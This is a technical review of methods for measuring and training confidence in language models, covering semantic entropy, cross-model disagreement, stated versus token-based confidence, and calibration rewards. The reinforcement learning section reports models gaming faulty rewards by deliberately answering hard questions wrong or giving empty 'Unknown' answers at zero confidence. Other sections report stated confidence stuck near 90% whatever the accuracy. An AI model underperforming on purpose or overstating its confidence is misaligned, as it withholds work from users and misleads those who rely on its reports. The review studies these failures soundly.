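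Kuhn and colleagues tested their method on four pretrained models from the OPT family, with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. On trivia questions, the largest model gave an average of 1.9 different answers in ten samples when it was right and 3.9 when it was wrong. Semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.79 for counting the groups of answers with the same meaning. On questions about a supplied passage, the figures were 0.77 and 0.66. The grouping was fairly reliable, matching the researchers' own labels 93% to 96% of the time in 300 cases they labelled by hand.

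The main later study is *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, by Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024). They aimed to detect confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that another random draw could have produced a different answer. For example, when asked about the target of a cancer drug, one model sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a very similar wrong one. They tested six post-trained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions, from trivia to biology and simple mathematics.

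| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true, after showing it its own samples | 0.698 |
| Entropy without grouping by meaning | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on hidden activations | 0.687 |

The trained classifier is a simple version of the small extra network. It did even worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no training, and its AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. In these tests, the models answered without the passages that would have helped them, because with those passages they made too few mistakes to study. Semantic entropy's advantage may therefore be smaller when a model has good sources.

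Longer texts need an additional step, because sampling a biography again may produce a paragraph about the person's family instead of their career. Farquhar and colleagues therefore had a model break GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people into 150 separate claims and, for each claim, write questions that it would answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three more times. The average semantic entropy over a claim's questions was better at predicting whether the claim was false than asking GPT-4 directly. But if the system discarded more than the worst 20% of claims, showing the model its own samples worked slightly better.

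### Making it cheaper

Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much compute as generating one, and grouping them by meaning adds more. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses Bayesian statistics to estimate semantic entropy and reaches the same detection performance with 41% fewer samples on average.

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) does away with repeated sampling at test time. The researchers sample several answers to each training question to compute semantic entropy, then train a linear probe to predict it from the model's hidden activations. For a new question, the probe needs only the activations from a single answer. Training doesn't require correct answers, since the probe's target is how much the model's own answers vary in meaning. These probes worked better on new kinds of task than probes trained to predict correctness, but in tests on Llama-2-7B they did worse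 than methods that use ten times as much computation. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), newer probes extend the idea to long texts.

Semantic entropy is still a common baseline, but papers use the name for different calculations, so a result for one version may not apply to another. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, uses a different model to judge implication than some earlier versions did. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) compares 25 samples with one claim and sorts them into those that support it, contradict it or do neither. With three groups, the entropy can't exceed 1.10 nats. Counting different answers is a useful check in these comparisons, because it came within 0.04 of the full method on trivia in Kuhn and colleagues' test.

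### What repeated sampling misses

If a model gives "Sydney" as Australia's capital in all ten samples, its semantic entropy is zero, just as if it had answered "Canberra" ten times. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't address errors that a model makes consistently, whether it learned them from false training data or from a reward for misleading people. More samples don't help, because semantic entropy depends only on the model's output distribution.

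Sampling answers from one model estimates the entropy of a single ensemble member and leaves out the ensemble formula's disagreement term. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) therefore classes semantic entropy as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty. That label is misleading when a model guesses a birthday it hasn't learned, because the date isn't random. Semantic entropy can detect such gaps because a pretrained model that hasn't learned a fact tends to spread its answers over many possibilities.

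Post-training may weaken that tendency. In the earlier yes/no example, reinforcement learning pushes the model from saying "yes" 60% of the time towards always saying it. Its semantic entropy falls from 0.67 nats to zero, although it is still wrong on 40% of the questions. The size of this effect in current models depends on how much training has concentrated their probability on a single answer.

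A model's sampled answers can also vary when it isn't ignorant. Asked to suggest a good novel, it may name ten different ones, all of them fine answers. This can happen with factual questions too. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when a television service had launched, some samples gave the year and others the exact day. The program put them in different groups and flagged a correct answer as a probable confabulation. Whether two answers count as the same depends on how much precision the user needs, which can't be determined from the samples alone.

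### Do models from different developers fill the gap?

Different companies have already paid to train separate models, so one can assemble an ensemble without training anything. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from Google, IBM, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. Let $s$ be the similarity in meaning of two answers, from 0 to 1. They defined

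$$\text{own spread} = 1 - \text{average } s \text{ between the model's own answers}$$
$$\text{total} = 1 - \text{average } s \text{ between its answers and the other models' answers}$$

and took the difference, total minus own spread, as epistemic uncertainty. Suppose one model always answers "Sydney", and of four others, three always answer "Canberra" and one "Sydney". With $s$ equal to 1 for the same city and 0 otherwise, the first model's own spread is 0 and its total is 0.75, so the whole 0.75 counts as epistemic.

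Unlike the disagreement term of a deep ensemble, this difference can be negative. If a model gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30%, and all the other models always give the first, its own spread is 0.42 and its total is 0.30, so the "epistemic" part is 0.30 − 0.42 = −0.12. Treating the total as a useful score is safer than interpreting the two parts literally.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested the score on ten tasks, including trivia, translation, summaries and mathematics. For a fair comparison, they took two answers from each of the five models and compared them with ten answers from one model. The total was better than a model's own spread at ranking right answers above wrong ones and at deciding which answers to withhold. Disagreement between models was most informative when a model's own answers varied little, which is where repeated sampling fails. Among the 5% of answers with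 the least spread, other models disagreed significantly more with the wrong answers than with the right ones.

The total also improved the AUROC for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Cross-model disagreement was most useful for tasks with a single correct answer. For open requests, such as the one for a good novel, two models may recommend different books without either lacking relevant knowledge.

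The choice of models matters as much as their number. Slightly altered copies of one model would agree too often, as Gleave and Irving suspected their fine-tuned copies did. Models of very different ability disagree too often, since a strong model may be right about an obscure fact while weaker models are guessing. Hamidieh and colleagues therefore chose models of similar size and performance from different developers.

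Even these models probably learned from overlapping collections of web text. If a misconception is common enough online, all five may repeat it, and then both the spread and the disagreement will be close to zero. Comparing models from different developers can reveal an error that only one of them makes, but detecting a shared error requires a source that doesn't depend on the same text.

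## Should confidence be read from token probabilities or asked for in words?

Repeated sampling takes many runs, but a single answer also comes with some evidence of how far to trust it. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes uncertainty, which describes the spread of possible answers to a question, from confidence, which describes one particular answer. Semantic entropy measures uncertainty, but a user who has one answer wants to know the confidence for that answer.

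### Several scores for one answer

Suppose someone asks a model who the third president of the United States was, and it answers "It was Thomas Jefferson". The model gave the four words, treated here as one token each, probabilities of 0.2, 0.9, 0.97 and 0.99. These probabilities and the other figures in the table are invented.

| Signal | Example | What it measures | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
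| Token probability | 17% | How likely the model was to write exactly these words | Token probabilities |
| Token probability, corrected for length | 64% | The same, as an average per token | Token probabilities |
| P(True) | 92% | How likely the model is to label the answer "True" when shown it | Token probabilities, second run |
| Stated percentage | "Confidence: 95%" | The number the model writes when asked | Text only |
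| Hedging words | "I think it was…", scored 80% | How sure the wording sounds | Text, plus a way to turn words into numbers |

The 17% is low mainly because the first token, "It", got only 20%. The model could just as well have begun with "Thomas", "Jefferson" or "The", although it assigned the name itself a very high probability. The length correction takes the fourth root of 0.17, which raises the score to 64%, but the score still includes the uncertainty about wording.

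The length correction can also hide doubt about the token that matters. If a 30-token sentence has 29 tokens with a probability of 0.99 and one important token, a year, with a probability of 0.3, the probability of the whole sentence is about 0.22, but the length-corrected score, its thirtieth root, is about 0.95.

One could add up the probabilities of all phrasings of a claim. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) notes that this sometimes works for simple claims, but that a complex claim has too many paraphrases to list. Fluent wording can also give a false statement high token probabilities. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", in which each word fits the words before it.

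### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Kadavath and colleagues had found that pretrained models were well calibrated on questions with lettered options. P(True) turns any answer into such a question:

1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Write a new prompt that contains the question and, after the label "Proposed Answer:", the sampled answer.
3. Add "Is the proposed answer: (A) True (B) False" and then "The proposed answer is:".
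4. Read off the probability that the model continues with "(A)".

As with other lettered options, the model no longer splits its probability among phrasings. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated on answers taken from existing multiple-choice tests, half of them right and half wrong, except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident.

A model's own answers were harder to judge. Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. Adding twenty solved examples improved calibration much more than AUROC. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own mistakes are harder to spot because the model rates them as plausible. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models.

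Showing the model more of its own answers also helped. The prompt lists five samples as "brainstormed ideas" before asking about one of them. In an example about the third president, the list has Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each, and the prompt asks about Monroe. The model can then compare Monroe with the alternatives instead of judging him alone. This improved results significantly on trivia, arithmetic and a word-prediction task, but helped less on computer programs and worked solutions to mathematics problems. Combining the five samples with 20 solved examples gave the best Brier score in every case, though it takes five runs to produce the samples and a longer prompt to judge them.

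All these results come from pretrained models. When Farquhar and colleagues later tested post-trained models, P(True) with samples had a lower average AUROC than semantic entropy.

### From trained percentages to prompted ones

Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to write its confidence as a percentage. They divided arithmetic tasks into sub-tasks by the number of digits and the format, and measured GPT-3's accuracy on each. If it got 19% of a sub-task right, they labelled every answer in that sub-task "19%", even answers to easy questions. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 10,000 labelled answers to addition and subtraction problems, and tested it on two other kinds of question. The calibration error in the table is an ECE with equal-mass bins.

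| Source of confidence | Several right answers: Brier | Several right answers: calibration error | Multiplication and division: Brier | Multiplication and division: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.220 | 16.4% | 0.155 | 19.0% |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.374 | 33.7% | 0.104 | 9.4% |
| Trained version of P(True) | 0.337 | 38.4% | 0.117 | 7.1% |
| One fixed percentage for all answers | 0.341 | 31.1% | 0.153 | 8.5% |

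The stated percentage did much better on questions such as "Name any prime number below 208", where the token probability is divided among many right answers. On multiplication and division, it did worse than both token-based scores and was less well calibrated than giving every answer the same confidence. Lin and colleagues' result shows that a model can learn to state useful confidence, but not that stated confidence is generally better than token-based scores.

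*Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) asked models for their confidence without training them to state it. For models fine-tuned with human feedback, it found that stated confidence could be better calibrated than the probability of the answer. It estimated that probability from ten samples rather than reading it from token probabilities. One of its prompts asks for several guesses and a probability for each, which makes the model consider alternatives.

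Xiong and colleagues got less encouraging results with GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna and Llama 2. Stated confidence was mostly between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and accuracy was much lower. With so few distinct values, many right and wrong answers get the same score, so no threshold can separate them.

Other prompts were inspired by human conversation. In one, the model gives a confidence for each step of its reasoning, and the program multiplies them. This lowers the overall confidence even if the model is equally sure of every step. For example, five steps at 95% give 77%. Suitable prompts greatly reduced the calibration error, but telling right answers from wrong ones remained difficult. Methods that used the models' internal probabilities did only slightly better. In one comparison, their AUROC was 0.605, against 0.522 for confidence stated in words, and both are close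 to the chance level of 0.5.

### Why the early results seem to conflict

*A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that stated confidence is better calibrated than raw token probabilities, but later reports that studies generally favour token-based methods for calibration. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers measured different things on different models.

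If a model writes 90% every time, its AUROC is 0.5, like system A's, but its ECE is 0 on a dataset where it is right 90% of the time and 0.5 on one where it is right 40% of the time. Its calibration can therefore look excellent on easy trivia and terrible on professional law, one of the subjects on which Xiong and colleagues' methods struggled. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, "AUC" summarises how accuracy changes as the system answers a larger share of the questions, so it is a different quantity from AUROC.

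Post-training can also change which measure is better calibrated. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested 80 models, including six Qwen3 models both before and after post-training. Token probabilities had a lower ECE than stated percentages in all six models before post-training, but stated percentages had the lower ECE in five of them afterwards. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the ECE of token probabilities rose from 31.0% to 36.3%, while that of stated percentages fell from 35.9% to 32.0%.

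Tao and colleagues write that post-training improved all three signals they tested, but in their full results the ECE of the token probabilities got worse in all six of these pairs. This is what we would expect if both early findings were right about different models, with token probabilities better calibrated than stated confidence in a pretrained model and post-training sometimes reversing that order. Either way, an ECE above 30% is very poor.

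### Comparing 80 models

Tao and colleagues used MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 difficult multiple-choice questions. In a single prompt, they asked for a short explanation, the letter of the answer, a percentage and, if the model was unsure, hedging words. Another model, Llama 4 Maverick, then scored the confidence expressed in the response's wording, with the percentage removed. The token score was the length-corrected probability of the whole response, including the explanation, which makes it a weaker signal than the probability of the answer letter alone.

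The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE: tokens | ECE: percentage | ECE: hedging | AUROC: tokens | AUROC: percentage | AUROC: hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 24.8% | 57.9% | 66.3% | 35.6% | 0.570 | 0.526 | 0.763 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.9% | 36.6% | 36.1% | 33.4% | 0.539 | 0.599 | 0.755 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.1% | 7.4% | 17.6% | 16.6% | 0.684 | 0.748 | 0.748 |
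| Grok 3 | 77.4% | 16.4% | 8.1% | 9.7% | 0.703 | 0.790 | 0.774 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.2% | – | 11.9% | 11.8% | – | 0.755 | 0.747 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 84.6% | – | 5.5% | 9.4% | – | 0.776 | 0.741 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 84.1% | 4.2% | 9.9% | 9.2% | 0.791 | 0.733 | 0.726 |

Averaged over all the models, hedging words were about 10% better than the next-best signal on both measures, and Tao and colleagues recommend them. But the average depends heavily on small models. Qwen3-0.6B gets three quarters of the questions wrong, yet its hedging apparently separates right from wrong answers better than GPT-4.1's does. Tao and colleagues explain that small models often fail to follow the instructions or express no uncertainty. The judge gives such responses a low score, and many of them are wrong, so the AUROC partly measures how well a model follows a format.

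The judge also receives the question and the explanation, so its score may sometimes reflect a mistake as well as the tone. Tao and colleagues tested the judge only in a small experiment, where it ranked phrases such as "almost certain" and "unlikely" in a sensible order. They also discarded 17% of all responses on average, because a program couldn't extract an answer or a confidence from them.

Among stronger models, the advantage of hedging disappears. In the full results, 14 models have an accuracy above 75% and scores for all three signals. Hedging had the lowest ECE for seven of them, token probabilities for six and the stated percentage for one. On AUROC, token probabilities were best for six models, the stated percentage for five and hedging for two, with a tie between the percentage and hedging for GPT-4.1. A signal for a capable model therefore has to be tested on that model, and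 on more than one measure, because GPT-4.1's token probabilities were the best calibrated of its three signals but the worst at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Results also vary by subject. In Tao and colleagues' tests of hedging words, the average AUROC was more than 10% higher on mathematics, physics, biology and health than on law, history, philosophy and psychology. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the specific rankings may not hold for current ones.

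### Does confidence change when the answer changes?

A good confidence score should stay the same when only the wording changes, and should usually move when the answer does. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested ten scores on 11 models for three properties:

- Robustness means that the score stays the same when someone rewords the instruction, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question".
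- Stability means that answers with the same meaning get the same score.
- Sensitivity means that answers with different meanings get different scores.

Robustness and stability are each 1 minus the average standard deviation of the scores, so 1 is perfect. For sensitivity, Xia and colleagues sample ten answers to each question, group them by meaning and compare the largest group with the smallest:

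$$\text{sensitivity} = \text{average}\,\bigl|\,\text{gap between the two groups} - \text{gap within the largest group}\,\bigr|$$

Here a gap is the average difference between two answers' scores. If a model gives every "Jefferson" 90% and every "Monroe" 40%, the sensitivity is 0.5. If it gives both names 90%, the sensitivity is 0.

A confidence score can do well on the usual measures even if it is completely insensitive to the answer. Xia and colleagues simulated a score based only on the exact difficulty of each question, so it could never help anyone choose between two answers to the same question. It had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, better than most of the real scores above.

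The table gives averages over the models on two sets of short factual questions.

| Questions and signal | ECE | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ: token probability | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| SciQ: P(True) | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| SciQ: stated confidence | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| PopQA: token probability | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
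| PopQA: P(True) | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| PopQA: stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

Stated confidence is extremely steady when the wording changes, but this steadiness has little value because stated confidence hardly changes with the answer's meaning either. P(True) and token probabilities vary a little more with the wording and respond much more to the meaning. Xia and colleagues suggest that scores computed close to the generation of the answer use more information from that process. P(IK), a model's probability that it can answer a question, depends only on the question, so its sensitivity to changes in the answer is zero.

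The changes in wording were mild, and all the questions were in English. Xia and colleagues also used GPT-4o to label which answers were correct and which had the same meaning, so its errors affect the scores.

### Internal estimate or figure of speech?

Xiong and colleagues suspect that models imitate how people talk about confidence, since people also prefer high, round numbers. The Qwen3 results are consistent with this. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. For the seven post-trained Qwen3 models without reasoning, this sum is between 90% and 93%, although their accuracy ranges from 25% to 70%. Their average stated confidence therefore seems to have little to do with their accuracy.

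Variation around that level can still be informative. The AUROC of stated percentages was only 0.526 for the smallest of these models but about 0.7 for those with at least 4 billion parameters. The simulation shows that a model could achieve this by recognising difficult questions, without assessing its own answer.

Lin and colleagues have some evidence that GPT-3 wasn't only imitating how people express confidence. In a version with five confidence levels, they replaced labels such as "low" and "high" with arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam", and the results were very slightly better. GPT-3 can't have learned from human conversation that "sam" means a particular level of confidence. The researchers also fitted a simple formula that predicted confidence from the number of digits, the operation and the number format. On multiplication and division, the formula's Brier score was 0.177,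 compared with 0.127 for GPT-3's stated confidence (lower is better). On questions with several right answers, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.297 for the formula and 0.290 for GPT-3. So GPT-3 had probably learned more than these rules of thumb, at least for some tasks.

But this was after GPT-3 had been trained on labels derived from its own accuracy. An assistant that writes "95%" without such training may not be reporting an internal estimate. Developers can also reward a model for accurate percentages, but its confidence may still not influence what it does.

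Hedging words raise the same doubt and are also hard to convert into numbers. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), language models largely put probability words in the same order as people do, but don't attach well-calibrated probabilities to them. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that researchers need a table, a fitted conversion or a judge model to turn such phrases into numbers. It gives 0.3 as a possible score for "I am not very sure". Tao and colleagues gave their judge an example in which an answer beginning "I'm not really sure about this, but I think" scores 0.6. The choice of score alone can change a model's ECE considerably.

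### Hidden probabilities and long reasoning

Tao and colleagues have no token scores for Claude, DeepSeek or OpenAI's o-series models. When a provider hides token probabilities, P(True) in its original form is also unavailable, but a user can still ask for a percentage. With Xiong and colleagues' "self-probing" prompt, which comes closest to P(True), the user presents the question and answer in a separate conversation and asks how likely the answer is to be correct. This method needs only text, but the result is still a stated number.

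Long reasoning creates a different difficulty for token probabilities. If a model writes out reasoning $r$ before its answer $y$, the overall probability of the answer is

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, r)$$

but a single response gives only $p(y \mid x, r)$ for one $r$. Suppose six out of ten lines of reasoning end in "so the result is 42" and the other four end in different numbers. After any of the six, the model will write "42" as its final answer with a probability near 100%, although it reaches that answer only 60% of the time. The final token then mostly shows that the model has copied its own conclusion correctly.

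Averaging token probabilities over the whole response avoids relying on the final answer's token alone, and it ranks answers surprisingly well. All six of the strong models whose token probabilities had the best AUROC were reasoning models. Turning on reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's AUROC from 0.572 to 0.785 for token probabilities and from 0.712 to 0.764 for stated percentages. Token probabilities therefore remain useful for open reasoning models, as long as one doesn't use only the probability of the final answer.

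Reasoning also lowered the ECE of Qwen3-8B's stated confidence from 32.0% to 7.3%, but perhaps only because its answers improved. Accuracy rose from 58.7% to 84.0%, and accuracy plus ECE, which equals average confidence if the model is overconfident throughout, was about 91% with and without reasoning. The model may therefore have stated roughly the same percentages in both modes, and those could be far too high again on harder questions.

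Repeated sampling doesn't need access to token probabilities either. Tao and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-32B without reasoning, drawing ten more samples for each answer and using the share that agreed with it as the confidence score. This gave an ECE of 8.2% and an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 14.9% and 0.705 for the best single-run signals.

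## Can reinforcement learning make stated confidence accurate?

Without special training, a model's stated confidence tends to stay near 90% regardless of its accuracy. Reinforcement learning can change this if the reward depends on the stated confidence as well as the answer. But under some plausible rewards, a model scores highest by deliberately answering hard questions wrong.

### Which rewards favour accurate confidence?

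Suppose a model's answer is right with probability $p$ and the model states a confidence of $c$. The Brier penalty is $(1-c)^2$ for a right answer and $c^2$ for a wrong one, so the expected penalty is

$$\begin{aligned} p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 &= c^2 - 2pc + p \\ &= (c-p)^2 + p(1-p) \end{aligned}$$

Only the term $(c-p)^2$ depends on the stated confidence, so accurate confidence is best, as under any proper scoring rule.

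The standard reward for reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its expected value is the probability $p$ that the answer is right, whatever confidence $c$ the model states. A wrong answer gets a reward of 0 whether the stated confidence is 99% or 20%, so this reward does not train a model to report doubt.

Rewarding calibration alone is worse. Even when confidence is accurate, an answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected Brier penalty of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for an answer with an even chance of being right but 0 for one that is certainly wrong. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tried this reward on a model they had already trained for accuracy. The model began to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which resulted in a perfect Brier score but zero accuracy.

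Their own method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), subtracts the Brier penalty from the reward for correctness. With $z=1$ for a right answer and $z=0$ for a wrong one,

$$R = z - (c-z)^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[R] = p - (c-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

If a model states its confidence accurately, its expected reward is $p^2$, where $p$ is the probability that its answer is right. This rises with $p$, so the model still does better by choosing the likelier answer. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, earns 0. Claiming 100% confidence in the 60% answer cuts its expected reward from 0.36 to 0.20.

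Not every proper scoring rule works in this formula. The logarithmic score adds $\ln c$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one, so with accurate confidence the expected reward is

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

At $p=0.5$ this is $0.5-0.69=-0.19$. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, more than an honest guess. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) calculate in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that deliberate failure is the better strategy whenever the chance of success is below about 65%. Doubling the weight of the Brier penalty in RLCR causes the same problem below 50%.

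Tan and colleagues also give a general test for proper scoring rules under which more confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises the reward for a wrong one. Such a rule is safe if, as stated confidence approaches zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR meets this condition because both rewards approach 0. Under the logarithmic reward, the penalty for a right answer grows without limit, so the condition is not met.

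### Do models exploit a faulty reward?

Damani and colleagues built a small prediction game in which a model could give an invalid answer with zero confidence. With the logarithmic reward, the model gave the invalid answer almost every time. With RLCR, it kept guessing and was right 34% of the time. But when they used the logarithmic reward on real questions, accuracy fell only from 62.1% to 59.5%, and they saw no sign of deliberate failure.

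Tan and colleagues did find it on real questions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on HotpotQA, a set of questions with source paragraphs, after removing two of the paragraphs at random. They also trained it on DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy.

| Reward | HotpotQA: easy | HotpotQA: medium | HotpotQA: hard | DeepMath: easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
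| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| RLCR with the Brier penalty doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Logarithmic | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Logarithmic, scaled down | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 53.3% |

With the doubled penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on the easy HotpotQA questions and over half on the hard ones, which would be expected if it stopped trying to answer questions it was likely to get wrong. Some of its answers were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The scaled-down logarithmic reward is safe for any confidence above about 0.5%, and it did no harm. On a third dataset, BigMath, the doubled penalty had almost no effect. Tan and colleagues do not establish what determines whether a model exploits a faulty reward.

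Safe rewards also differ in how heavily they penalize overconfidence relative to underconfidence. Under RLCR, overstating or understating confidence by 20 percentage points lowers the expected reward by 0.04. Another safe reward gives $c$ for a right answer and $c+\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. At $p=0.5$, overstating by 20 points lowers its expected value by 0.055, while understating by 20 lowers it by 0.032. With perfect training, this difference wouldn't matter, because accurate confidence maximizes expected reward in both cases. In practice, rewards that penalize overconfidence more tended to produce less overconfident models. But with the reward in this example, accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems was only 33.1%.

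### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model, in the following way:

1. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1.
2. A program checks the answer against a reference and computes the RLCR reward, plus a reward for following this format.
3. GRPO updates the model, using 32 responses to each question.

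The experiment used 20,000 HotpotQA questions. A third came with both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third with one and a third with neither, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The table compares RLCR with otherwise identical training that rewards only correctness, and with a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier that predicts whether the correctness-trained model's answers are right. The "new tasks" columns show averages over six other question sets, on trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

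| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | New tasks: accuracy | New tasks: ECE | New tasks: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 53% | 0.54 | 53.3% | 40% | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 37% | 0.50 | 53.9% | 46% | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, plus classifier | 63.0% | 7% | 0.66 | 53.9% | 24% | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3% | 0.69 | 56.2% | 21% | 0.68 |

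RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on the task it was trained on, but it was only modestly good at separating right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.69. When trained on mathematics instead, RLCR and the classifier had the same expected calibration error of 10%, but the classifier had the higher AUROC, 0.78 against 0.67.

The reward improved calibration much more than the written analysis did. When the RLCR model skipped the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only from 3% to 9%, and its responses were less than half as long. Asking the correctness-trained model for the same analysis reduced its ECE only from 37% to 34%. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the RLCR reward and also has the model state its confidence in the reasoning.

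### Why confidence collapses onto a few values

Training can lower a model's ECE by moving its usual confidence closer to its average accuracy, without teaching it much about which answers are likely to be correct. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) report this effect in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Before confidence training, Qwen3-8B and two other open models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. During RLCR training on mathematics, Qwen3-8B's ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise, and it continued to state only a few different confidence values.

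The cause is that reinforcement learning can only reward what a model already does. If the model writes the confidence value $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the push towards that value is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - \bar u)$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for writing $c_i$ and $\bar u$ is the average reward over all the values it might write. Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right, and the model says "95%" in 99 cases out of 100 and "40%" in the other one. The push towards "40%" is 0.003. If the model used both values equally often, it would be 0.076, about 25 times as strong. A rare value thus gets little support even when it is exactly right.

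Wang and colleagues propose a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, which they call CalibSFT:

1. Sample 50 responses to each training question and record the share that are right.
2. Give each response a target confidence halfway between that share and its own result (1 or 0). If 30 of the 50 are right, the target is 80% for the right responses and 30% for the wrong ones.
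3. Select equally many responses for each target value, because 61% of the raw targets are exactly 0 or 1.
4. Train the model to state these confidences on all the responses, but to imitate the reasoning only of the right ones.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over eight sets of mathematics problems and eight other sets of questions.

| Training | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: ECE | Mathematics: AUROC | Other tasks: accuracy | Other tasks: ECE | Other tasks: AUROC |
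|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 64.2% | 31.5% | 0.732 | 43.9% | 51.5% | 0.642 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 14.5% | 0.824 | 44.0% | 31.2% | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 8.6% | 0.863 | 45.7% | 18.2% | 0.713 |

Adding CalibSFT to four other reinforcement learning methods also reduced their ECE and raised their AUROC. It doesn't replace them, because on the other tasks CalibSFT alone had an AUROC of 0.612, lower than the untrained model's 0.657.

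These results also show that RLCR on its own improves discrimination on test questions, even though AUROC stayed flat during training. Damani and colleagues report that their model's confidence covers the full range from 0 to 1. The starting model may explain part of the disagreement, since Damani and colleagues mostly used a pretrained model, while Wang and colleagues started from a post-trained one that was already very confident. When Damani and colleagues tried Qwen3-8B too, RLCR cut its ECE on HotpotQA only from 34% to 23%, and the AUROC reached just 0.58.

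### Confidence before and after reasoning

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained models to state their confidence both before and after reasoning. The early confidence can only be about the question, like P(IK), and its target is the share of right answers among 32 attempts at that question. The late confidence can also take the answer into account, like P(True), and its target is whether that particular attempt was right.

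At first, the early confidence also collapsed to a few values. GRPO compares 32 responses to the same question, all with the same early target. If the model states nearly the same early confidence each time, the early rewards hardly differ and the other rewards outweigh them. Finlay and colleagues therefore rewarded only the early confidence and the format for the first 400 of 500 training steps in a 7-billion-parameter model, and for the first 100 steps in a 30-billion-parameter model.

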